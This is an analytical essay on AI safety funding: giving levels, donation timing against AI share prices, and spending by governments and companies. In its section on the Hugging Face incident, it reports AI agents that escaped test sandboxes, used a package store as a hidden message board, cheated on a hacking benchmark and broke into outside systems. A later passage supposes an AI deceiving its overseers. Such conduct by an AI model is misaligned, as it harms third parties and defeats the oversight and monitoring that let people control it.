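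The OpenAI Foundation has since sped up its giving. In June 2026 it planned to invest more than $1 billion over the following year, a target that includes grants approved but not yet paid. By late September it had approved over $750 million and paid nearly $200 million, according to Inside Philanthropy figures cited by Manifund. In December the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) that the foundation had approved $1 billion over the previous eight months and paid several hundred million. A billion dollars is 0.6% of the foundation's assets.

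Little of this money is visibly for safety. In June the foundation was completing more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, which covers biological threats, cybersecurity and AI's effect on young people as well as the safety of AI models. By 1 November it had not published a list of those grants. It has published more about its other programmes. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets, and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) lists 163 local nonprofits that share $50 million.

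Anthropic's money belongs to individuals, so there is no single budget to examine. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that all the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. He added that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company had promised to match. These pledges are to charity in general. The company went public in November 2026, and Stein-Perlman expected that staff could not sell freely until about six months after that, so most of this money could not have reached AI safety groups yet.

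Berger told Smith that Coefficient had "basically no idea" what these donors would bring, because they are separate people. He also expects new donors to follow the advice of existing organisations like Coefficient well under half the time.

### Why the wealth may not become spending

Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford University who took the other side of the conversation in Asterisk, pointed out that the rich gave away only about 1% to 1.5% a year after earlier waves of wealth. The gap between that rate and Ransohoff's 10% matters more than the disagreement over the size of the pool. This table shows how much would be spent on AI safety each year under each combination of giving rate and pool size.

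| Money available for AI safety | 1.5% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | $0.6bn | $2bn | $4bn |
| $100 billion | $1.5bn | $5bn | $10bn |

If these sums came on top of the $1.85 billion expected in 2026, total giving would rise to between 1.3 and 6.4 times that amount. With an exponent of 1, marginal value is inversely proportional to total giving, so it would fall by the same factor. At either end of that range, a donor whose shares rise tenfold would do better to hold them than to give now, provided that time isn't short and that governments and companies don't add much more funding.

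Reich blamed the low rate partly on donor-advised funds, which give donors the full tax benefit at once and let them choose the charities later. The law sets no minimum payout, and the firms that manage the accounts earn fees on whatever stays in them. An Anthropic employee with a demanding job and no giving plan might leave the money there for years. Berger was less worried, because he understood that these funds pay out about 20% a year on average, compared with the 5% that American law requires of private foundations. Reich replied that this average combines accounts that empty quickly with accounts that sit untouched.

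Public promises have a mixed record too. Two advisers to technology donors wrote in Fortune (2026) that people had done an underwhelming job of keeping the Giving Pledge, the 2010 commitment by very rich people to donate most of their fortunes.

But people who work at AI companies may have a reason to give faster than earlier donors did. Reich said that if they expect AI to transform the economy within ten years, that belief should lead them to spend before then. The OpenAI Foundation may also have to spend more. Berger suspects that it will eventually become a private foundation, which would generally have to pay out about 5% of its assets each year. On $167 billion, that would be over $8 billion a year for all its causes.

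Luke Muehlhauser, who makes AI grants at Coefficient, wrote in May 2026 that dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), he said the obstacle to spending this money was that very few people can assess proposals and recruit founders. He expected each new grantmaker at Coefficient to move at least $30 million in the first year. Without that hire, the money would usually go unspent for another year.

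The writer Scott Alexander replied that he could name five organisations that could each use another $10 million. SFF hires part-time evaluators who find such groups within a month or two, so he didn't see why Coefficient needed so many specialists. Muehlhauser answered that some good groups were waiting for donors other than Coefficient, others were waiting for its staff to review them, and some could use more money but not well enough to meet its standard. He added that the new staff would also spend much of their time creating new organisations, which takes longer than choosing among applications. Coefficient's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* likewise says that the funder receives no promising applications for most of the work it would like to fund.

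Alexander's objection shows that a shortage of grantmakers is different from a shortage of uses for money. Giving Coefficient more money to allocate may achieve little this year, but a donor who can judge projects without its help may achieve a lot. The shortage of grantmakers can also ease quickly. Coefficient approved $10 million for a new mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation, and most of its grants above $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks date from 2026. BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety, made 27 grants before 2026 and about 1,250 more by November of that year.

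### Where an outside donor still has an advantage

In its October 2025 post, Coefficient Giving said it could typically direct outside donors to grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant. If so, a new donor could do more good per dollar than the field's main funder, even though that funder had just doubled its giving.

Part of the advantage comes from projects that Good Ventures chooses not to fund, such as the work of some conservative AI policy groups. Part comes from grantees that limit how much they accept from any one source. If a policy group wants no more than half its budget from Good Ventures, each outside dollar lets it accept another dollar from Good Ventures. European policy groups also benefit from having European donors. Coefficient also hoped that other funders would notice opportunities it had missed, as had happened when it was slow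 to expand technical safety work.

The 2-to-5 figure compares two donors on the same date, so it can't show whether the value of an extra dollar has changed over time. If the value of Good Ventures' last dollar halved, an outside donor's dollar could still be worth the same multiple of it while doing half as much good as before.

Coefficient's September 2026 post gives no updated figure. The closest later evidence is Muehlhauser's remark in May that money from other donors was scarcer than Coefficient's. Coefficient's growth might have increased the advantage of outside money, since a group that wants half its budget from other sources needs more outside money whenever Good Ventures offers more. New donors such as Astralis and Beckers would reduce that advantage by supplying more independent money.

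Donations from Anthropic's staff may not reduce the value of other donors' money as much for groups that examine AI companies. Astralis refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees, and a policy or auditing group with the same rule would still need independent donors after Anthropic's staff began giving large sums. According to TNW, funding for outside scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on the share prices of the companies under scrutiny. If those prices fell, a donor with no AI shares could be especially useful to such a group.

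### Has marginal value already fallen?

People close to AI safety funding expect the value of each extra dollar to fall. Berger advised donors who can spend now to give faster, because there may be fewer cheap funding gaps to fill once more money arrives. Stein-Perlman also guesses that another doubling would lower the value of a donation.

If yearly giving has risen 3.3 times since 2025 and nothing else has changed, the formula gives a rough estimate of how far marginal value has fallen: by a factor of 3.3 with an exponent of 1, 2.3 with 0.7 and 1.8 with 0.5. The true fall would be smaller if some of the 2026 money pays for later years.

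But in 2025 Coefficient Giving saw many more concrete opportunities than in the recent past, because better AI systems had given researchers new tools, more qualified people wanted to work on safety, and politicians had become more interested. This raises k, the constant in the formula that stands for the quality of the available opportunities. With an exponent of 0.7, k would have to rise by a factor of 2.3 to offset the growth in giving.

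Donors' behaviour in 2026 suggests that good projects had not run out. SFF recommended $63 million in its main round, more than the $14–28 million it had expected. A smaller fund, grantmaking.ai, received 581 applications for $1 million in total funding. Its reviewers endorsed 91, and it funded 33 projects. Coefficient Giving says it still finds many grants it is excited about, though it also turns down good proposals. It has a reason to sound optimistic, because it is recruiting donors, founders and staff.

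Marginal value could still have fallen a lot, because a project can be well worth funding and yet much less valuable than the projects donors funded two years earlier. Measuring any fall would require comparing the weakest grants that funders accepted in 2024 with the weakest they accepted in 2026. The published totals count only dollars, so it is unknown whether marginal value has fallen, or by how much.

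## Have governments and AI companies taken over the work?

Governments and AI companies did much more about AI safety in the second half of 2026 than before, but they have not taken over the work. The British and American testing institutes together get roughly a twentieth of what private donors expect to give in 2026. AI companies reacted faster than governments, and probably on a larger scale, after their own models broke into other organisations' computers, but most of what they added protects their own systems.

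### What the government institutes spend

Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, is one of the largest and best-funded government bodies of its kind. By May 2026 it had about 100 employees and £360 million ($480 million) of government backing, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, expected about $10 million for the year.

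The gap is smaller than it looks, because the British total covers several years. The government's June 2025 Spending Review gave the institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The government set day-to-day budgets for three years and investment budgets for four, so the institute gets roughly £60–80 million a year ($80–107 million), or eight to eleven times as much as its American counterpart.

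In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the pledge to security incidents that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models caused during testing. Spread over three years, that is about $54 million a year, or 3% of what private donors expect to give in 2026. With an exponent of 1, it would lower the marginal value of a donor's dollar by about 3%, even if the institute spent all the new money on work the donor would have funded.

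Most of the money pays for people who try to make models misbehave. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and its staff needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of a new version of ChatGPT. It was the only government body outside the United States to test Anthropic's Mythos model before wider release, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. It also studies whether models recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. A smaller share of the money goes to outside researchers. SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* describes a £5 million fund with grants of up to £200,000, enough for 25 grants of the maximum size.

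The institute can't make AI companies do anything, and the companies don't tell it how they train their models. It also struggles to hire. The New York Times reports that staff below senior leadership earn at most £145,000, and that many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there. An extra £120 million may therefore buy less testing than you would expect from the budget, at least for the first year or two.

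### Promises and powers in late 2026

The rest of the political response is mainly proposals and legal powers. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. So far the compact is a proposal, and it adds nothing to yearly safety spending.

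The European Union has gone further, because its AI Act is already law. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. These powers could matter more than a grant programme, because a company with $50 billion in yearly turnover would risk a fine of up to $1.5 billion and might spend a good deal on safety to avoid it.

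In the United States, Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Strong AI legislation is now more likely, but President Trump could veto it. The British budget is the clearest case of new money for safety among the government announcements of these months.

### The Hugging Face incident

The companies had a more direct reason to act. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Agents running on those models escaped from the test and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the fullest account.

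The trouble began two months earlier, while OpenAI was training research models it did not plan to release. Many of the training environments gave the agents no internet access and no way to contact each other. But the agents could reach an internal store of software packages, and on 12 May one of them left a note there asking others for a missing file. The store became a message board. On 26 May an agent found a way to reach the internet through the store, and agents later shared such methods on the board.

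An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled the later response did not know how much it mattered. On 4 July heavy agent activity knocked out the package store. The security team rebuilt it, which incidentally erased the message board. The hacking tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

The test, ExploitGym, requires a model to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Stuck agents looked for solutions elsewhere. They found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet, used them to enter the company's servers, and spread from there. Most had already obtained the hidden answers by cheating, but they carried on because the test's public documentation described a further check on how a model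 had found its answer. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the intrusion did not raise their scores.

Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's alarm did not go off until 19 July. By then, the agents had also gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI connected the two events the next day. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports Hugging Face's account, which also describes an agent that gained higher privileges and moved through Hugging Face's internal systems.

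OpenAI already had tools that might have prevented this. It used other AI systems to read its models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during the hacking tests. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitor after studying this incident. In a later test, models attacked infrastructure over 100 times less often when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

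It is not clear that more grants for monitoring research in 2025 would have stopped the attack, because the company already had the method but had not applied it where it was needed. Outside inspectors with access to the tests might have noticed this, and a rule requiring monitoring everywhere might have prevented it.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI stopped some research immediately after the incident. It then paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the models it planned to release, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. The system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and staff must then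 pause the run unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This monitoring relies partly on what models write about their own reasoning. Fortune pointed to research, some of it from Anthropic, showing that these written accounts are not always an accurate guide to a model's goals.

A second escape came soon afterwards, on 20 September, when an agent assigned to look up information got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to the Beijing news site 千龙网, the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a human reviewer had it three minutes later. In July, by contrast, the agents had been inside Hugging Face for more than a week before OpenAI's alarm went off. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI abandoned the affected training run and paused work on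 its latest models, the second such halt in three months. OpenAI also delayed a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any such run on a frontier model. A safety case is a full, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this standard an aspiration and said it would be hard to hold AI to it. By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company had introduced safety cases and a review before each model moves from research to staff use and then to release. Training now takes place offline, and a central system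 can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

Anthropic disclosed three escapes of its own after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. 千龙网 reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability teams and paused non-essential training. It had argued in August that its guardrails already prevented behaviour that might call for a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described both companies as taking precautions but not stopping.

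Alarm did lead to effort within weeks in 2026, but whose alarm mattered is less clear. Senator Bernie Sanders threatened action on 10 August, eight days before OpenAI announced its slowdown, and TechSpot wondered how much the threat had influenced the company. The threat can't explain OpenAI's first measures, which it took in July. Sincere concern may have contributed, as may fear of further attacks, lawsuits or new laws.

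### How much the companies spend

AI companies generally don't publish their safety budgets or how many safety staff they employ. The most useful number is OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it monitors. If OpenAI spent $2 billion a year running models in training and tests that need monitoring, the monitors would cost $400 million, more than Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025. The $2 billion is hypothetical, and the 20% doesn't apply to OpenAI's other computing.

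The cost of safety work should also grow. OpenAI requires monitoring for all tool use by its Astra models because it thinks they can find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says Astra is the first model the company has classified as this capable, and later models will presumably be classified the same way.

These sums are still small compared with total investment in AI. The big technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly on chips and data centres. If the total were $400 billion and 1% went to safety, that would be $4 billion a year, more than twice what private donors expect to give in 2026. A small change in company budgets could therefore exceed all private donations, but it would lower the marginal value of those donations much less if the companies funded different work from the donors.

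AI companies also contribute by delaying their own work. OpenAI says that securing its research systems caused great cost and delay. A pause gives everyone more time, and donors cannot buy one directly, though they can fund people who argue for it.

The companies' efforts have also made some work funded by early donations more valuable. METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research investigated the July incident independently. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company to examine its models and monitoring.

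### Do donors only replace company money?

One argument that reached donors in September 2026 is that much of their spending changes nothing, because companies would have done the work anyway. On this view, safety work protects a company's brand and helps it avoid lawsuits and regulation, so the company keeps paying for it until another dollar would earn more if spent on better products.

We can write this down. Let x be what a company spends on some kind of safety work and d what donors spend on the same work. The company gains B(x + d) from having the work done, and B′ is the gain from one more dollar. If a dollar spent on better products earns r, the company stops when

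B′(x + d) = r.

With diminishing returns, only one total, T, satisfies this equation. The company therefore spends x = T − d, so each donated dollar leads it to spend a dollar less. If T is $100 million and donors give $10 million, the company spends $90 million on safety and has $10 million more for its products. The donors have added nothing to safety and may have sped up AI development slightly.

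The classic theory of charity also predicts this complete crowding out, but it is more plausible here because a company that wants a secure test environment has little reason to care who paid for it.

The result depends on donors paying for exactly what the company would have bought, but research often lowers the price of safety instead. A company facing a 20% monitoring cost may watch only its riskiest work. If donors paid for a method that cut the cost to 5%, the company might monitor everything, and even the same budget would buy more monitoring. Other companies could use the method too, including some that would never have paid to develop it.

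For work that companies don't want, such as methods for checking whether countries obey an AI treaty or campaigns for stricter laws, the argument leads to the opposite conclusion, that donors should fund it. T is zero for such work, so a donation replaces no company money and counts in full.

T can change, however. A company might have refused outside assessors in 2023, but by late 2026 OpenAI was inviting four groups in. Donors who funded assessors early created something new, while a donor who starts now may be paying for work that a company would pay for itself, unless the assessors refuse company money to stay independent. The case for premise 3, that new money lowers marginal value, is strongest for this kind of work, even if company spending never appears in a list of safety grants.

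### Does preventing small incidents do little good?

The second half of the argument is that visible accidents make companies, governments and the public more aware of the risk. This leads to more safety effort, which makes accidents rarer, but then people relax and effort falls. Effort settles at a level that seems adequate given the accidents people can see, which may be far below what is needed if an AI system hides its dangerous behaviour.

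As models become more capable, the same precautions allow more accidents, so the level of precaution that companies settle on keeps rising. On this view, OpenAI's precautions had fallen behind its models, and the Hugging Face incident led OpenAI to strengthen them.

If that is right, a donor who prevents small accidents may achieve little, because the accidents would have prompted others to make the same effort a little later. Prevention could even do harm, since an early scare might have led to a treaty while AI was still too weak to escape human control for good. By this reasoning, it may be better to develop some safeguards now but use them only once models are dangerous enough to need them.

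The events of 2026 support the claim that a large accident raises effort, but they give less support to the claim that small ones do. In late May, OpenAI's staff saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet, yet the company made no major change until outsiders had been harmed. The small warnings had little effect, at least inside OpenAI, so preventing them would have reduced awareness there very little.

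The September escape was also small, but it led to a pause and public disclosure because a monitor caught it and people with authority knew within minutes. Monitoring can reduce harm and also raise awareness by making accidents easier to see. A thermostat model that treats safety work only as hiding warning signs leaves this out. Public awareness still depends on companies reporting what they find, which is one reason the disclosure part of the Manchester Compact could be important.

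An accident could also become impossible to contain. If there are ten serious incidents a year, each with a 1% chance of this, the chance that it happens at least once is about 9.6%. If safety work prevents five of the incidents, the chance falls to about 4.9%. To cancel that benefit, the alarm from those five incidents would have to lower later risk by nearly five percentage points. A single incident might do that if it led to a treaty, but the argument includes no estimate of this effect.

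Its defenders could answer that the 1% should be close to zero for now because today's models can't take over. That may be true of the July models, but somebody would have to recognise when it stopped being true and switch on the safeguards in time. OpenAI failed at an easier version of this task when it left a working monitor out of its hacking tests.

It is also too early to tell whether the other half of the thermostat model is right. Effort rose after July, but companies may or may not relax after a quiet year. If OpenAI keeps its new monitoring rules through 2027 with few visible incidents, that will be evidence against the model. For now, the commercial half of the argument is a good reason not to fund work that companies would pay for themselves. The half about incidents identifies a real downside of preventing them, but doesn't show that the downside is as large as the benefit.

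### When recognition brings the wrong money

Governments that take AI seriously may spend mostly on expanding it. The 2025 Spending Review set aside £2 billion for Britain's AI plans, and 12% of that went to the AI Security Institute. Civil Service World also lists up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit and a twentyfold increase in computing power for AI research.

The balance shifted somewhat after the incidents. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) still presents the October package as a way to spread AI's benefits and expand British AI firms as well as protect the country. But EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) counts £415 million of the £621 million in itemised spending as security. The institute's extra £120 million is about 19% of that £621 million. Much of the security money goes to general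 protection against hackers, including £70 million for a centre that deals with software vulnerabilities.

The package also includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI against biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide the laboratory with up to £200 million in resources. A donor who wanted to fund this kind of biosecurity would now be competing with the government and these companies.

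Officials also tend to pay for work on risks that voters and ministers already understand. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute in February 2025, Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote that the word "Security" better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A ministry can defend a grant to a well-known professor or a test of a famous model more easily than a speculative research idea or a salary for someone without the usual qualifications. Under its new name, though, the institute still funds work on less familiar risks, including grants for human oversight of autonomous systems.

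National rivalry is a greater danger. In September, Trump agreed with Chinese president Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers. He then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there, as Condon reports. A government that learns from an accident how powerful AI has become may decide that it must build more powerful systems before its rival does. Money for such a race would not make premise 3 true, but it would shorten the window, which is premise 4. An even more alarmed government might instead conclude that nobody could win the race safely, and try to negotiate a halt.

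New money can also go to the donor's opponents. If donors pay for campaigns to regulate AI, companies may spend more on lobbying against them. In a simple model, the chance of passing a law is A / (A + L), where A is what campaigners spend and L is what their opponents spend, both in millions of dollars. Another $1 million of campaigning then raises the chance by about L / (A + L)². If each side spends $10 million, the extra million adds about 2.5 percentage points. If the opponents spend $100 million instead, it adds only 0.8 points. It also adds 0.8 points if they spend just $1 million, because the campaigners are then already likely to win.

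As opposition grows, a campaign dollar therefore becomes more valuable until the two sides are equal, then less valuable. A count of safety spending would miss this, because S excludes the lobbyists' money. But companies don't oppose every rule. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to require AI developers and users to secure the systems they control. It also wants governments to give cyber defenders advanced AI, which could bring AI companies more customers. Donors who want rules that would slow those companies down can expect less help from them.

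## Do AI-linked assets rise before, during or after recognition?

Shares in Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that data centres use for AI, rose almost eightfold between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the end of 2024. In early December 2026 they were at about the same level as at the end of 2024, although Coefficient Giving was by then committing six times as much money a year to AI safety as in 2024. So most of Nvidia's gain came before most of the new safety money. Anthropic's shares, by contrast, rose most in 2026, when giving was also growing fastest.

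### Prices move when investors change their minds

A share price depends on what investors expect a company to earn. It rises when they raise their expectations, and it can stay flat while AI improves quickly if they already expected the improvement. Public or government opinion affects the price only if it changes what investors expect.

Suppose a share will be worth $100 if AI transforms the economy and $10 if it doesn't. Ignoring interest and risk, investors will pay the average of the two, weighted by how likely they think each is. The share costs $14.50 when they put the chance of transformation at 5%, and $55, or 3.8 times as much, when they put it at 50%. Certainty would raise the price to $100, only 1.8 times as much again. By the break-even rule, a donor who owns the share at $55 should wait for certainty only if marginal value will fall by a factor of less than 1.8. With an exponent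 of 1, total safety spending must therefore grow by less than 80% for waiting to be worthwhile.

The example assumes investors are right about the $100. If they also underestimate what AI companies will earn, more of the gain comes late.

The objection to holding therefore depends on the order in which different groups recognise what is coming, and on how much time passes between one group and the next. Suppose investors accept in 2027 that transformative AI is near, governments and other donors start spending heavily in 2029, and 2031 is the last year in which safety work can change the outcome. A donor who sells in 2027 can fund a three-year project while money is still scarce and get the result in 2030. If investors don't accept this until 2029 and the donor waits until then to sell, the same project finishes in 2032, a year too late. A one-year project would still finish in time, but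 many other funders would be looking for similar projects.

Investors have good reasons to move before governments and foundations do. A fund manager can buy shares within minutes of changing her mind, and she profits only if she buys before others agree with her. Governments have to pass budgets, and foundations have to find people who can judge proposals. In 2025, Nvidia's value rose from $4 trillion to $5 trillion in 79 trading days, according to The Marietta Times.

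But the gap shrinks when other donors spend early because they expect newcomers, or when the newcomers' own money comes from AI shares.

### How much warning would the market give?

Under his 2022 post on mission hedging, Michael Dickens shared unfinished notes on when it makes sense to buy AI shares. He set three conditions: the takeoff must be slow, it must begin early enough for donors to spend most of their money, and publicly traded companies must drive it. Dickens gave the whole thesis a 35% chance by multiplying a 70% chance of a slow takeoff by a 50% chance that it would leave enough time. He thought the 70% was too high, and he gave no separate probability for the third condition.

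A commenter replied that the 50% also seemed a bit high, unless Dickens had already allowed for investors catching on early. Buying AI shares is a bet that AI safety donors know something most investors have missed. Investors might learn it well before AI made the economy double faster, and the shares would then rise while there was still time to spend the gains. The commenter had no good way to predict when this would happen, because it is easier to see that an asset is underpriced than to tell when others will notice.

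This view assumes that AI improves gradually enough for weaker systems to impress investors years before the decisive ones arrive. In a fast takeoff, share prices might give almost no warning. In a middle case, shares might soar once AI can do most jobs, but the same systems would already be speeding up AI research, and the decisive ones would be only months away. A donor who sold at once could still have too little time to use the money.

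Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, has argued that economic growth is a poor guide to how much time is left. The deadline that matters for safety is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Advances in AI would cause both that point and faster growth, but different AI abilities might cause each, and the delays would differ. He sees no strong reason for the two to coincide and thinks the point of no return could well come years before growth speeds up.

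One reason is cost. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to do many jobs more cheaply than people can, and companies have to design products, test them and build factories. A single AI system that costs a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive for most of those jobs, but it might be able to secretly steer a political faction.

An AI system with aims of its own might not need to win power openly. If its developers had used a faulty safety method, it would only have to persuade the people in charge that the method had worked, and many respected people would probably already be saying that it had. Rival governments might also keep their best systems secret, and those systems would then have little visible effect on the economy.

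As a historical parallel, Kokotajlo notes that European powers dominated the world's oceans and ruled most of the Americas by 1700, but world economic growth did not really pick up until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on such comparisons and accepts that the point of no return could also come during an acceleration in growth or years after it.

His argument requires only that AI can take control of events faster than it can change the economy, which could happen without a sudden jump in AI abilities. In one of his scenarios, AI improves gradually and profitable early systems alarm everyone, but economic growth stays ordinary until after the point of no return. Shares in the companies that sold those early systems would presumably have risen long before that point.

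The two positions are compatible because the commenter was writing about share prices and Kokotajlo about growth. Together they suggest that a donor should not use economic growth as the signal to sell. The estimate in the 2019 discussion of Milan Griffes's post was that a donor might have only a year or two to spend the gains after the end of a four-year doubling of the economy. The donor may be able to sell well before then if investors react to early AI products. If Kokotajlo is right, a donor who waits for the doubling may have no time to spend the gains.

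### The record from 2022 to 2026

The last column of this table shows what a dollar put into Nvidia on the day of ChatGPT's release was worth at each date.

| Date | Event | Value of $1 in Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | $1.00 |
| End of May 2023 | Nvidia gains 36% in one month | $2.20 |
| Start of November 2023 | Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit; Britain and the United States announce state AI safety institutes | $2.40 |
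| End of 2024 | Coefficient has committed $168 million in the year | $7.90 |
| End of June 2025 | Britain has just allotted its institute £240 million | $9.30 |
| Late October 2025 | Nvidia passes $5 trillion | about $12 |
| End of 2025 | Anthropic is worth roughly $300 billion | $11.00 |
| End of May 2026 | Anthropic raises $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion | $12.50 |
| End of July 2026 | OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face | $11.90 |
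| 6 October 2026 | Nvidia peaks, in the month when Britain promises its institute another £120 million | $14.20 |
| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic goes public at $83 a share | about $9 |
| 4 December 2026 | Anthropic trades 45% above its offer price | about $8 |

Most of the Nvidia figures come from compounding the monthly returns in *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)* (2026). The shares lost 13.7% in December 2022, then gained 239% in 2023 and 171% in 2024, so a dollar grew to $7.90 (0.863 × 3.39 × 2.71). The $12 figure for October 2025 comes from de Acosta and Liu's *How Nvidia became the first $5 trillion company, in 4 charts*. The October 2026 peak uses data from Total Real Returns (2026), and the last figure uses the intraday price of $136.81 in 每日经济新闻's *英伟达股价跌幅超过9%* (2026).

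The size of the gain depends heavily on the starting date. Nvidia lost half its value in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT came out. Stock Analysis' *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)* (2026) lists the company's value as $736 billion at the end of 2021. Someone who bought then had between four and five times their money in December 2026, compared with eight times for someone who bought eleven months later.

Whether the gain came before recognition also depends on what counts as governments recognising AI's importance. When they were holding summits and setting up institutes, the dollar invested in Nvidia had grown to only $2.40, and about four fifths of the gain up to December 2026 came after that. But the early institutes were small, and the value of a donor's dollar depends on when governments and other funders started to spend. Most of that spending came after the Nvidia investment had reached $7.90.

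### Would holding have paid?

Coefficient's commitments grew by a factor of at most 3.7 between 2023 and 2024, while the Nvidia holding had grown by a factor of 7.9 by the end of 2024. Under the break-even rule, even with an exponent of 1, a dollar held until then did roughly twice as much good as a dollar given at the start.

The result reverses after 2024. From the end of that year to 4 December 2026, the holding hardly grew, while Coefficient's yearly commitments rose sixfold. A dollar held over that period did about a sixth as much good as a dollar given at the end of 2024 if the exponent is 1, and about three tenths as much if it is 0.7.

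The fall in Nvidia's price in late 2026 is only part of the reason. A donor who sold at the October peak would have had 1.8 times as much money as at the end of 2024, but giving it then would have done only 0.3 times as much good as giving the original sum at the end of 2024 with an exponent of 1, or half as much with an exponent of 0.7.

These estimates use one funder to represent the whole field. They also assume the available projects were no better in 2026 than in 2024, though Coefficient thought they had improved. With an exponent of 0.7, projects would have had to become about twice as good for a donor who sold at the October peak to break even. Nobody at the end of 2024 could have known that Nvidia's best years for this purpose were over.

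Anthropic's owners did better over the following year. The company's valuation was "approaching $300 billion" in December 2025, according to Fortune's *Anthropic plows toward an IPO*. In late May 2026 it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Dividing one valuation by another overstates the gain on an existing share, because part of the increase was the new investors' cash. Excluding the money raised in May and November, the gain was about 4.4 times at the November offer price and about 6.4 times at the price on 4 December.

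Private giving to AI safety grew by a factor of about 3.3 between 2025 and 2026. With an exponent of 1, a dollar held in Anthropic from December 2025 and donated a year later would do nearly twice as much good as a dollar donated at the start, provided the owner could sell at the December 2026 price.

### Anthropic's public offering

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in its IPO on 19 November 2026, raising a record $81 billion. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a lower valuation at the same closing price, perhaps because the two figures include different shares.

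The price then swung widely. It fell as low as $73.85, and in the week to 1 December it rose from around $82 to more than $110. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, attributes the recovery to news that Anthropic's models might have broken some quantum-encryption standards and that the company had joined a share index run by MSCI. The first concerned what AI can do, but the second could raise the price without anyone recognising AI progress, because funds that copy an index have to buy the shares in it whatever their managers think of AI.

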